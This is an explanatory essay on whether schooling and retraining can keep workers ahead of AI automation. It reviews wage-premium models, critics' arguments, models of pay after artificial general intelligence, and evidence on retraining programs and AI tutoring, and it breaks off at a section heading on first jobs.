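# Can education and retraining keep workers ahead of AI automation?

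## The race between education and technology, and the case that AI ends it

Education and retraining are the usual policy answer to technology that destroys jobs. As machines took over farm, factory and clerical work during the twentieth century, the United States opened high school to most teenagers, then expanded college, and later paid to retrain adults for new occupations. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* quotes a line President Bill Clinton liked to use, "what you earn depends on what you learn." Artificial intelligence (AI) puts this link between schooling and pay in doubt, because it can already produce research, writing and analysis that employers used to need graduates for.

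The doubt covers three questions. The first is whether training helps the person who takes it. The second is whether it helps displaced workers, meaning people who lost a steady job because an employer cut, moved or automated the work, when very many of them train at once. The third is whether any skill would keep its value under artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. If a warehouse worker retrains as a nurse and doubles her pay, that is good evidence that training can help a person. It is weak evidence that training would help a million warehouse workers, and no evidence about an economy in which machines do the nursing.

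Economists usually track the value of schooling with the college wage premium, which is how much more college graduates earn than workers without a degree. They express it as a percentage or as a difference in log wages (for small gaps, one log point is about 1%). American graduates earned about 39% more than high school graduates in 1980 and 79% more in 2000, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* The gap stopped growing after 2000.

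### Schooling against technology

The standard explanation of such movements comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in the 1970s pictured wage inequality as the outcome of a race. Technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the premium widens or narrows according to which grows faster. Two Harvard economists, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, tested the idea on ninety years of American data. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, divide the workforce into college and non-college labor and assume that employers pay each kind what an extra worker of that kind adds to output. In slightly simplified form, the premium is then

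log(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − log(S / U)]

Here w_S and w_U are the wages of college and non-college workers, S/U is the supply of college workers relative to non-college workers, and D is the relative demand for college workers, measured in logs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers swap one kind of worker for the other when relative wages change. When σ is high, a shortage of graduates barely changes the college wage premium, because employers can hire non-college workers instead.

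Suppose σ is 1.6, and technology raises the demand for graduates by 3% a year while colleges raise the relative supply by 2%. The premium then rises by (3 − 2)/1.6, or about 0.6% a year. If supply grows by 4% instead, the premium falls by about 0.6% a year.

Goldin and Katz estimate σ at 1.64, which means a 10% rise in the relative supply of graduates cuts the premium by about 6%. From 1915 to 1960, supply outgrew demand by about 1% a year and the premium shrank. Supply grew by 3.77% a year from 1960 to 1980 but by only 2% a year from 1980 to 2005, when the premium rose by 0.9% a year. Those figures imply that demand grew by about 3.5% a year after 1980 (2 + 1.64 × 0.9), so if supply had kept growing at its earlier pace, the premium would have fallen slightly. By 2005 the premium was back at about its 1915 level. Supply and demand do not explain every change in the premium. Goldin and Katz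 estimate that union strength, wartime wage policy and other temporary forces held it 14 log points below its trend in 1949.

This is a better case for education than its critics tend to allow. But graduates earn more because they are scarce, so each additional graduate lowers the wages of the others. That reduces inequality and helps workers without degrees, though it is less good for people who borrowed money to get one.

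The account fits the years since 2000 less well. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) extended the series to 2023. He estimates that rising returns to education explain about 75% of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33% from 2000 to 2023, and he concedes that the model "needs tweaks" for this century. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. They find that new technologies need skilled people at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. In their model, this burst raises the college premium by 32%, and the gain begins to reverse in the 2010s.

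The college wage premium has fallen outright since 2022, from about 87% to about 78% in 2026 (0.626 to 0.575 in log terms), according to the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. By the usual supply-and-demand accounting, this is the first sustained fall in the relative demand for graduates since their series begins in 1914. Wages grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning those where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. The three economists link roughly 28% of the drop to that pattern and call the link noncausal. The blog's commentary does not treat AI as the driver.

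In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) look more closely at how AI might do this. They reason that schooling mostly supplies knowledge that can be written down, which chatbots now provide cheaply, while judgment gained through practice is harder to copy. They compared the most exposed quarter of US occupations with the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the exposed group, a year of schooling had been worth 7.5 log points of pay. That return fell by 0.55 points, or about 7%, relative to the other group, so schooling still pays in these occupations, but slightly less than it did. An extra year of experience became worth 0.26 points more to people three years into a career and 0.12 points less to people with twenty-five years behind them. The same comparison dated to the start of the pandemic shows no effect, so Covid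 is unlikely to explain these changes.

Two features of the Goldin–Katz model limit what we can learn from it about AI. It explains only relative wages, so a graduate wage premium of 80% is compatible with everyone's pay rising or everyone's pay falling. It also assumes that some human skill stays scarce. The equation allows demand for graduates to grow more slowly or even shrink, but it has no term for a machine that replaces both graduates and non-graduates. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points to a further assumption, that people will keep acquiring skills as they always have even when students can hand the hard parts of learning to a machine.

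### Racing with machines

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew the optimistic conclusion in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that workers should race with machines by learning to do what computers do badly: having new ideas, spotting broad patterns and handling complex communication. One of their examples was freestyle chess, in which people and computers play as teams. At a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines to help them. The example is weaker now because chess engines have become so strong that a human partner adds little. The advice may still be sound for a worker choosing a course this year, but as a forecast it holds only if computers remain bad at these tasks.

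Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation's effect on wages depends on which tasks it removes. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers seemed bound to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% while their employment has fallen by 32%, and inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% while their employment has grown by 175%. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic but left them the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training in the inventory clerks' job, leaving counting and stocking, which most people can do. Exposure to automation is therefore a poor guide to who needs retraining, since some accounting clerks would have missed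 a raise if a program had moved them all into another trade.

Autor and Thompson also reject the "lump of expertise fallacy," the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master. US statistical agencies did not recognize web designer as an occupation before 1990, or data scientist before 2018. But they add that new expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete; displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Retraining is meant to close that gap. Technology has not always displaced unskilled workers first and given others time to keep ahead of it. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers soon after 1815, and working-class living standards began to rise only after five decades of industrial innovation.

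### Where four critics think the ladder breaks

Martin Ford, a software developer and author, has argued since 2009 against relying on education to protect workers from automation. Ford (2013), in *Technology is Killing Jobs for Skilled, College Educated Workers*, quotes his earlier prediction that automation would reach knowledge work, especially entry-level jobs, and that school-leavers would crowd into the trades and push out people better suited to them. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he describes the skills ladder as a pyramid, with fewer jobs at each higher level. If a hundred people train for ten jobs, ninety won't get one, however good the training. Ford (2015), in *Education is not an adequate defense against the rise of the robots*, adds that only a minority of people have the ability and motivation to excel in technical fields.

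But the top of the pyramid has grown before. Relative supply growth of 2.87% a year, Goldin and Katz's figure for 1915 to 2005, compounds to about a thirteenfold increase, and employers absorbed it without any lasting fall in the premium. Ford's answer, in Business Today's *Interview with Martin Ford*, is that education worked well when automation was mainly mechanization because people could move to other kinds of work, whereas AI will hit everything at once. His argument then depends on how general the technology turns out to be rather than on the shape of the pyramid.

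Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, starts from the generality of AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and a rising sea marks what machines can do. The sea covered arithmetic long ago. Workers can keep moving uphill while there is higher ground, but general AI is by definition the point at which the water covers the summits. That would leave nobody employed, whereas Ford's pyramid still has a few jobs at the top. Tegmark still offers young people some questions to help them pick careers that machines will reach late. To those who reply that new jobs have always appeared, he describes two horses in 1900 assuring each other that there will be new jobs for horses too. The analogy is a bad guide to how people would live, since horses could not own shares or vote, but it is a fair objection to treating past labor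 markets as a guarantee.

In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind accepts education as the best response for now but sets out two limits to it. Some people cannot learn the skills that the remaining work requires, and others will learn them but find too little demand for human work. Susskind separates frictional technological unemployment, where jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or refuse that kind of work, from structural technological unemployment, where there are too few jobs. Training can fix a lack of skills but not a lack of jobs, so a government that mistakes a job shortage for a skills shortage will spend heavily on training and achieve little.

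The historian Yuval Noah Harari is known for predicting a "useless class" of people with no economic value. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he allows that new jobs may appear but doubts that a laid-off cashier could become a cancer researcher. He adds that the few who managed such a change would have to retrain again if their new occupation disappeared a decade later. Many might lack the mental stamina to keep doing this, even if good courses and jobs were available. This is the hardest of the critics' claims to test, because so few workers have yet had to change occupations this often.

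### Pay when machines can do all the work

Tegmark's case is the most pessimistic about education, and economists have begun to model it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (the chips, data centers and other computing resources that AI systems use), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and moving goods, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges. In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work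 may stay human because automating it is not worth the compute.

Restrepo rejects the common objection that comparative advantage would protect a share of the essential work for people, as it does for a small country trading with a large one. He argues that if only people did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything else grew, and it would soon be worth using compute for that task too.

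Once machines can do all the bottlenecks, human work and compute simply add up. With no supplementary work in the picture, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. A worker then earns A times the compute needed to replicate the most demanding thing that worker can do. People in supplementary jobs that stay human earn less than this, since at a higher wage automation would be worthwhile. Because Q grows and H does not, labor's share of national income tends to zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, all of today's computers together at about 10^21, and the long-run limit perhaps as high as 10^54.

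Restrepo does not discuss education, so the implications for schooling here are an inference. If compute costs $0.20 a unit, work that needs 100 units an hour can pay at most $20 an hour. Training that qualifies the worker for work needing 150 units raises the cap to $30, so courses could still be worth taking after AGI. GDP growth alone would not raise the cap, which would stay at $30 even if the economy doubled because its data centers doubled. The reward for training would also depend on the price of compute. At $0.10 a unit, the two jobs would pay $10 and $15, so the course would add $5 an hour instead of $10. Years of study would be a poor guide to which skills to learn, because work that is hard for people may need little compute. Ford noticed the same thing in 2015, when software could already write news stories but robots still struggled to match a human hand and eye.

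One extension of the model has a better outcome for workers. When Restrepo assumes that AI also does scientific research, better technology multiplies the output of both people and compute, and his equation for that case implies that wages rise with it. Better technology therefore raises the cap on wages, although building more data centers does not, and labor's share of income still shrinks toward zero.

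Average wages in the model end up at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could form a separate zone without AGI and produce what it produced before, so a competitive economy cannot pay workers as a whole less than that. But this result applies only to the total, so some workers can still lose. A scarce skill earns a premium until machines can do the last task that depends on it, and if that happens suddenly, the wage drops at once to the cost of the compute. Since much of a degree's value comes from the scarcity of the skills it provides, wages may fall most for the people with the most schooling.

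Other models are bleaker. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that the simplest are automated first. If task complexity has no limit and enough of the work is highly complex, people always have work to do and wages can rise forever. If human abilities stop at some level of complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment, because there is then too little capital for the available labor. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument years earlier. According to the summary in Xconomy's *The Missing Middle Class* (2014), he argued that growth first takes off, and then wages fall faster than prices until people cannot afford what the machines make.

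Part of the disagreement is about land, energy and minerals. People in Restrepo's walled-off zone are safe only if they need nothing that data centers also use. Otherwise they must bid against the AGI economy for those resources, and Korinek and Suh find that such scarcity makes wages fall further. Restrepo admits that his proof does not hold in this case, but he argues that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and returns to scarce resources would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, which would leave a worker who owns no land worse off.

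Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, consider the gain to workers "much less assured." They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers would start from partial automation and could lose during the transition to full automation, especially if machines take their most expert tasks. Owners of AI might also turn their wealth into political power, and then nothing would guarantee that workers received even the value of what they produce. In workers' favor, compute may be unable to replace some jobs, such as those of athletes, whom people watch because they are human.

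The reply also questions how soon any of this could happen, but some of its evidence is out of date. Thompson and colleagues cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as a sign that AGI might need vastly more compute. The best scores have since risen well above that. Their point about cost is more durable, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, though gains in the chips that run AI have held up better. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate may not apply to office work that needs no cameras or new equipment. Where it does apply, someone who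 retrains at forty could retire before the cost of compute sets their wage.

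## What evaluations of retraining programs have found

Retraining helps workers only if it teaches a skill well enough for an employer to pay for it, however long that skill stays ahead of machines. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month, thought federal courses mostly fail at this. In a July 2019 interview excerpted in OnTheIssues' *Andrew Yang Jobs*, he said "We're terrible at retraining" and put the success rate of federal programs for displaced manufacturing workers in the Midwest at between zero and 15%.

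The number has no clear source. Yang gave the same range for Iowa that August. Erin Jordan, who checked it for The Gazette's *Andrew Yang's claims about robots, retraining in Iowa appear off the mark* (2019), asked the campaign where it came from and got no reply. The experts she consulted did not recognize it, though one of them, Mike Hicks of Ball State University, thought academic studies supported the lower end of the range.

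It is also unclear what Yang meant by success. The Labor Department reported that 74% of Iowans in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, had found new work by January 2017. Yet a 2012 report prepared for the same department found that TAA participants earned no more than a comparison group after four years. Both findings could be right, because a job-finding rate doesn't measure what a program adds. If 74 of every 100 trainees find work, and so do 74 of every 100 similar people without training, the program has no effect on employment. Yang's range is far too low for a job-finding rate, but an effect of 15 percentage points would be at least five times the average for American programs.

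Job-finding rates also don't measure most of the harm from losing a job. Displaced workers lose more from lower pay in their next jobs than from time out of work, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a Chicago Fed article.

### The average program

Randomized trials are the most reliable way to measure a program's effect. They assign people by lot to the program or a comparison group, so researchers can attribute later differences to the program. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomized US studies in a paper Anthropic published in August 2026. On average, the offer of a training slot raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs, reports slightly lower averages from the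 same review, about 2 points and $800. Because some people decline the offer, the gain for those who attend is probably somewhat larger.

That return is modest, but "terrible" seems too harsh. Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and that the programs roughly break even overall. The United States is not unusual. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review of 40 programs for unemployed workers, reports that they raised the chance of finding a job by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

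Even a large retraining program would do little to reduce unemployment. Retraining a million displaced workers would cost the government about $13 billion and leave 20,000 to 30,000 more of them in work than without the program, at a cost of $430,000 to $650,000 per additional worker employed. Together, the million workers would earn about $1 billion more a year. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so even 30,000 extra jobs would cut the unemployment rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Roodman and Massenkoff write that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate."

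This arithmetic may still overstate the benefits of retraining, because it assumes that trainees would each gain as much in a program of a million as in one of a few hundred. When a trainee takes a job that somebody else would have got, a trial records a gain although total employment has not changed. This hardly matters for a small program in a large city, but it could matter a great deal with a million trainees, especially in the job shortage that Susskind describes.

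The people in these trials also differ from many of the workers AI might displace. Most were young or had low incomes, and they trained for about six months to become nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders. Any of these jobs may be a step up for someone earning $20,000 a year, but a laid-off accountant would probably take a pay cut. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes, so we can't assume that a professional would gain the same $1,000.

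Returning to college, which the review doesn't cover, might help a professional more. Leung and Pei (2023) estimate that enrolling raised the earnings of unemployed workers in Ohio by 6% after three to four years. This is weaker evidence than a trial because people choose whether to enroll.

### Why sector programs do better

A few programs, known as sector programs, have much larger effects. In a sector program, the provider builds its training with employers in one high-demand industry, screens applicants, and places graduates in jobs there. Well-known examples are Year Up United, which serves young adults; Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs; Project QUEST in San Antonio; and WorkAdvance, a model that four providers tested. According to Work Shift, the best sector programs have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

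Lawrence Katz and three colleagues examined the sector trials in 2022. They found that graduates earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and only partly because they were more likely to work. Someone who trains as a nursing aide can find a job and still be poor, so the choice of target job matters as much as the teaching.

Trials are expensive, and fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programs in the United States have had one. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gap with tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025. They train a machine-learning model on people who did not take part in a program to predict earnings from work history, family circumstances and neighborhood. They then use it to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program. The estimated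 effect is the trainee's actual earnings minus this prediction.

Comparisons of this kind have a poor reputation because motivated people are more likely to enroll, and tax records don't measure motivation. So Chetty and colleagues checked their method against 37 randomized trials. Its estimates matched the trials' closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The method's typical error was about $2,070 a year, slightly less than the trials' own error of $2,130, which comes from their small samples. The match was worse for welfare-to-work and subsidized-job schemes than for ordinary training.

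Chetty and colleagues then used the method to estimate the effects of programs in years and cities where nobody had run a trial. A trial of Year Up United in 2013–2014 had found a gain of $9,627 a year. The new estimated gain was $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017 and $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022. They think the rise reflects programs learning from experience.

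The largest gains came from programs that placed trainees in internships and jobs in well-paid industries. Programs that only taught skills, or only subsidized low-wage jobs temporarily, produced much smaller gains. Within Year Up United, gains were larger at the sites and in the years with more placements. Placements were not randomly assigned, so a strong local economy could explain some of this pattern. However, the pattern is consistent with what Katz and colleagues found in the WorkAdvance trials.

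The gains also last. Programs with large effects after two years still had large effects ten to fifteen years after enrollment. About 90% of Year Up United trainees changed jobs within five years, and those who did still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted. Chetty and colleagues suggest that such gains may survive changes in the labor market. This is plausible for ordinary changes but less certain for AI, because the training tracks in their data include IT and customer service, and most of the earnings they observed came before AI could do much of that work. Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

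Screening is one obstacle to copying Year Up United everywhere. In the WorkAdvance trials, only about one applicant in five passed. Providers screened applicants before the lottery, so the comparison group had passed too, and screening does not by itself inflate the measured effect. But the result applies only to the kind of person who passes. A provider that admitted everyone might see smaller gains, and employers might stop trusting its graduates.

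Employer ties and local knowledge are also hard to copy. Roodman and Massenkoff note that providers can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track regional demand for skills, and that many attempts to replicate sector programs have failed. Effects can also vary widely between sites of the same program. Using the tax records, Chetty and colleagues calculate that predicting the effect at one of Year Up United's better sites (one standard deviation above the mean) from the national trial result would be off by about $7,000 a year.

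Programs that are hard to copy may still be able to expand. Year Up United's average effect more than doubled between 2007 and 2017. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* ranks sector programs among the most successful education and training efforts for disadvantaged US workers, while acknowledging problems of cost and scale. Roodman and Massenkoff want funders to expand a leading program rapidly for a specific group of workers and measure the results. This seems the right test, and it would be better to run it before a wave of layoffs than during one.

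### Displaced workers and AI-exposed workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for helping people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. It offered free training, income support during training, and help with job search and relocation. A 2012 evaluation found discouraging results, but it followed participants for only four years. Because people who study full-time give up earnings at first, the evaluation may have ended too early to capture later gains.

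Benjamin Hyman, an economist now at the New York Fed, later found a better comparison. Labor Department investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for TAA. Some investigators were more lenient than others, and cases reached them more or less at random, so similar groups could get different decisions by luck. In a 2018 paper, Hyman compared such groups and found that approved workers had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, but by then their yearly advantage had disappeared. The pattern fits Harari's worry that people will have to retrain more than once, and it differs from the lasting gains of the best sector programs.

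Hyman's estimate covers the whole package of training and income support, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the courses. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the people it was designed to help. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. A similar program for AI would be harder to run, because a firm that lays off staff may not know how much was due to software and how much to weak sales. Roodman and Massenkoff think the approach is worth considering for people who can show they lost their jobs to AI, though they might be a small share of those affected.

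*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US federal law funding job training. The study began with more than 1.6 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023, and matched trainees with similar people who had received only help with job search. Trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, a gain roughly 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers who trained for more general work.

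An extra $1,470 a quarter is nearly $6,000 a year, about six times the average in the randomized trials. The estimate may be this large partly because it leaves out people who trained and then found no work. Hyman and colleagues required complete records and earnings in every quarter they observed, which cut the 1.6 million spells to about 108,000. They followed earnings for only three quarters after the program. Caseworkers also decided who could train, and may have favored people with better prospects. Most of the gains came from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. If training works best in those conditions, it may raise earnings less in a recession caused by AI.

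*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) starts from about 23 million completed periods of WIOA participation, but scores only the small share with wages and occupations recorded both before and after the program. Scores range from −1 to 1, with half the weight on changes in wages and half on whether people moved into less routine work, which was harder to automate with earlier computers. The median score was 0.01, where zero means no change. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Many of those who changed occupation stayed in routine work. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up only 2% of WIOA training.

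The two studies differ mainly in whom they count and what they measure. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's records received training, so their overall result mostly describes people who got help with job search. They also had no comparison group, and low earners may have recovered some of their lost pay without any program. Their score leaves out people who stayed out of work, which makes the programs look better than they were. Hyman and colleagues, by contrast, estimate what training adds for people who find work.

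Their measures of exposure also differ. Jacobs and Canedy would count a payroll clerk who becomes a marketing analyst as a success because the clerk has left routine work, but the new job may be more exposed to AI than the old one. They acknowledge this, but argue that AI had barely affected the labor market in the years they cover. Hyman and colleagues use AI exposure, although in the earlier years their measure also mostly captures routine office work. The findings are compatible because WIOA training may raise pay for those who get it and find a job, while the system as a whole moves few people into jobs less exposed to automation.

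### Singapore's national experiment

American programs reach a small share of workers. Singapore has tried to make retraining a normal part of adult life through SkillsFuture, which the government launched in 2015. Citizens aged 25 and over received S$500 to spend on approved courses. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over, for a narrower list of courses meant to improve job prospects. Since 2025, people in that age group who study full-time can also claim half their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. This allowance helps because a 45-year-old with a mortgage can rarely go months without income, even if the course is free.

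Take-up is high by American standards. About 260,000 people used their credits in 2024, up from 192,000 in 2023, according to the government agency SkillsFuture Singapore. But like the share of Iowans who found work (74%), these counts don't measure how much difference the program made. Some people would have paid for the course themselves, and others may have taken it for pleasure or because an old credit was about to expire.

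No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the credits or the allowance on wages. Doing so is difficult because the government gave the credit to every eligible citizen at once, which left few comparable people without it. Researchers could instead compare people just over forty, who qualify for the larger credit and the allowance, with people just under forty.

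## What experiments and employment data show about learning, first jobs and careers

Most people in those evaluations trained before AI could tutor them or guide them through unfamiliar work. AI might now make retraining faster, or let people do a new job with less training. It might also take over the junior jobs where people have traditionally learned a profession.

### Doing a job with AI and learning to do it

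The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents whose employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) notes that the gains went mainly to less experienced agents, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. Even when the tool was down, agents worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had probably learned something from it.

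Those agents were improving at a job they already had. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested something closer to a career change in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They gave 573 management consultants, most of whom had no coding experience, data science problems that ChatGPT could not solve on its own. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The rest got similar training in the websites that programmers consult. On a scale set by the average data scientist's performance, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Consultants who could already code a little matched the data scientists in coding and statistics.

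Wiles and colleagues then took ChatGPT away and asked participants technical questions on the same topics. They found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more, and this group was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. An afternoon is too short to learn data science, so this is weak evidence that AI prevents learning. But it does mean employers can't infer what people know from work they did with AI. That may not matter if the tool is always available, but pay is then a problem, because an employer has little reason to pay extra for analysis that any consultant with ChatGPT can do, and even less if a newer model can do it without the consultant.

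*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Two-thirds of the lawyers got a drafting tool built by Google, and independent attorneys graded drafts without knowing who had used it. After 90 days the tool raised drafting scores by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. When the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI, those with at least seven years' experience did better if they had used the tool for three months. Juniors showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong results and more weak ones among them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, reports Autor's view that AI makes performance more equal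 but skill less equal.

The result for juniors is less certain than that phrase suggests. A Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports a gain of 0.45 standard deviations for senior lawyers and says that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them from the group without the tool. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so juniors could have gained as much as seniors without the trial detecting it. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage. Google paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors.

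Other studies have found that using AI can either weaken or improve people's skills. Singh and colleagues describe programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library, saved little time, and were worse at reading and debugging code afterwards. They also cite experienced endoscopists who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before working routinely with AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in their work did better later without it. The results may differ because of whether people still do the hard thinking themselves. A student who uses AI to get oriented still has to write the analysis, while a programmer who lets AI write the code doesn't practice writing it.

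### Can AI tutors speed up retraining?

Sal Khan, founder of the educational nonprofit Khan Academy, is the best-known advocate of AI tutoring. Few families can afford a personal tutor, and a teacher with 30 students can't tutor each one individually. Khan hoped that Khanmigo, a chatbot launched in 2023, would fill this gap by asking students questions instead of giving them answers. In a TED talk that year, quoted in *Lessons from Khanmigo* (Pedley-Smith, 2026), he forecast "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen."

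Three years later, in the Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan called the chatbot "a non-event" for many students, who "just didn't use it much." He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom waiting for students to ask for help. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, took this to mean that the idea that software could tutor as well as people was dead. Mishra (2026) wrote of a tutoring revolution "that wasn't" in *Why Sal Khan’t*.

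In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan replied that only the first version had disappointed and that it had worked as designed for students who engaged with it. The new version prompts students to explain their reasoning, so they don't have to recognize that they need help. Khan Academy reports that product tests between October 2025 and April 2026 led to an improvement of six percentage points, and it expects more students to learn from each tutoring session as a result. This progress is useful but far short of what Khan forecast in 2023.

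Results are better when schools set aside time for an AI tutor. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) cites three such trials. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school program with an AI tutor raised secondary students' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. In Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months raised math scores by slightly more. Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-taught class. Results also depend on the tutor's design. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, those who practiced with ordinary ChatGPT later did worse on an exam than classmates who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

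All of these trials tested school or university students, and none measured whether anyone found a job. Displaced workers probably have a stronger reason to ask for help than school students do, so low use in schools may not predict low use among adults. Shorter courses would help people who can't go long without pay. But the retraining programs with the largest effects owed much of their success to screening and job placement, which a better tutor doesn't provide.

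Peterson's main concern is which skills schools will choose to teach. In his model, a school gives more teaching time to skills that AI makes easier to teach, without foreseeing that AI will also lower the pay for them. He calls this the education trap. Suppose an hour of coding lessons and an hour of negotiation lessons would each add $10 to a student's yearly pay. An AI tutor makes the coding lesson twice as effective, so the school expects it to add $20 and moves hours from negotiation to coding. If AI coding tools then cut the pay for coding skills by three-quarters, the coding lesson adds only $5, compared with $10 for the negotiation lesson.

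The trap exists only if the skills AI teaches well are also the ones it replaces. Peterson surveyed 20 educators on how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The rank correlation was 0.377, which means that for two skills picked at random, the one educators think AI will help more to teach is also ranked as easier to replace about 69% of the time. The evidence is thin, since each educator rated only eight of the 90 skills, so each skill got fewer than two ratings on average, and both the ratings and the ranking are predictions. But Peterson argues, plausibly, that skills with set procedures and checkable answers are easier for AI both to teach and to perform. The danger is smaller for a six-month course than for a four-year degree, because pay has less time to change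 before the student starts work.

### Are first jobs disappearing?

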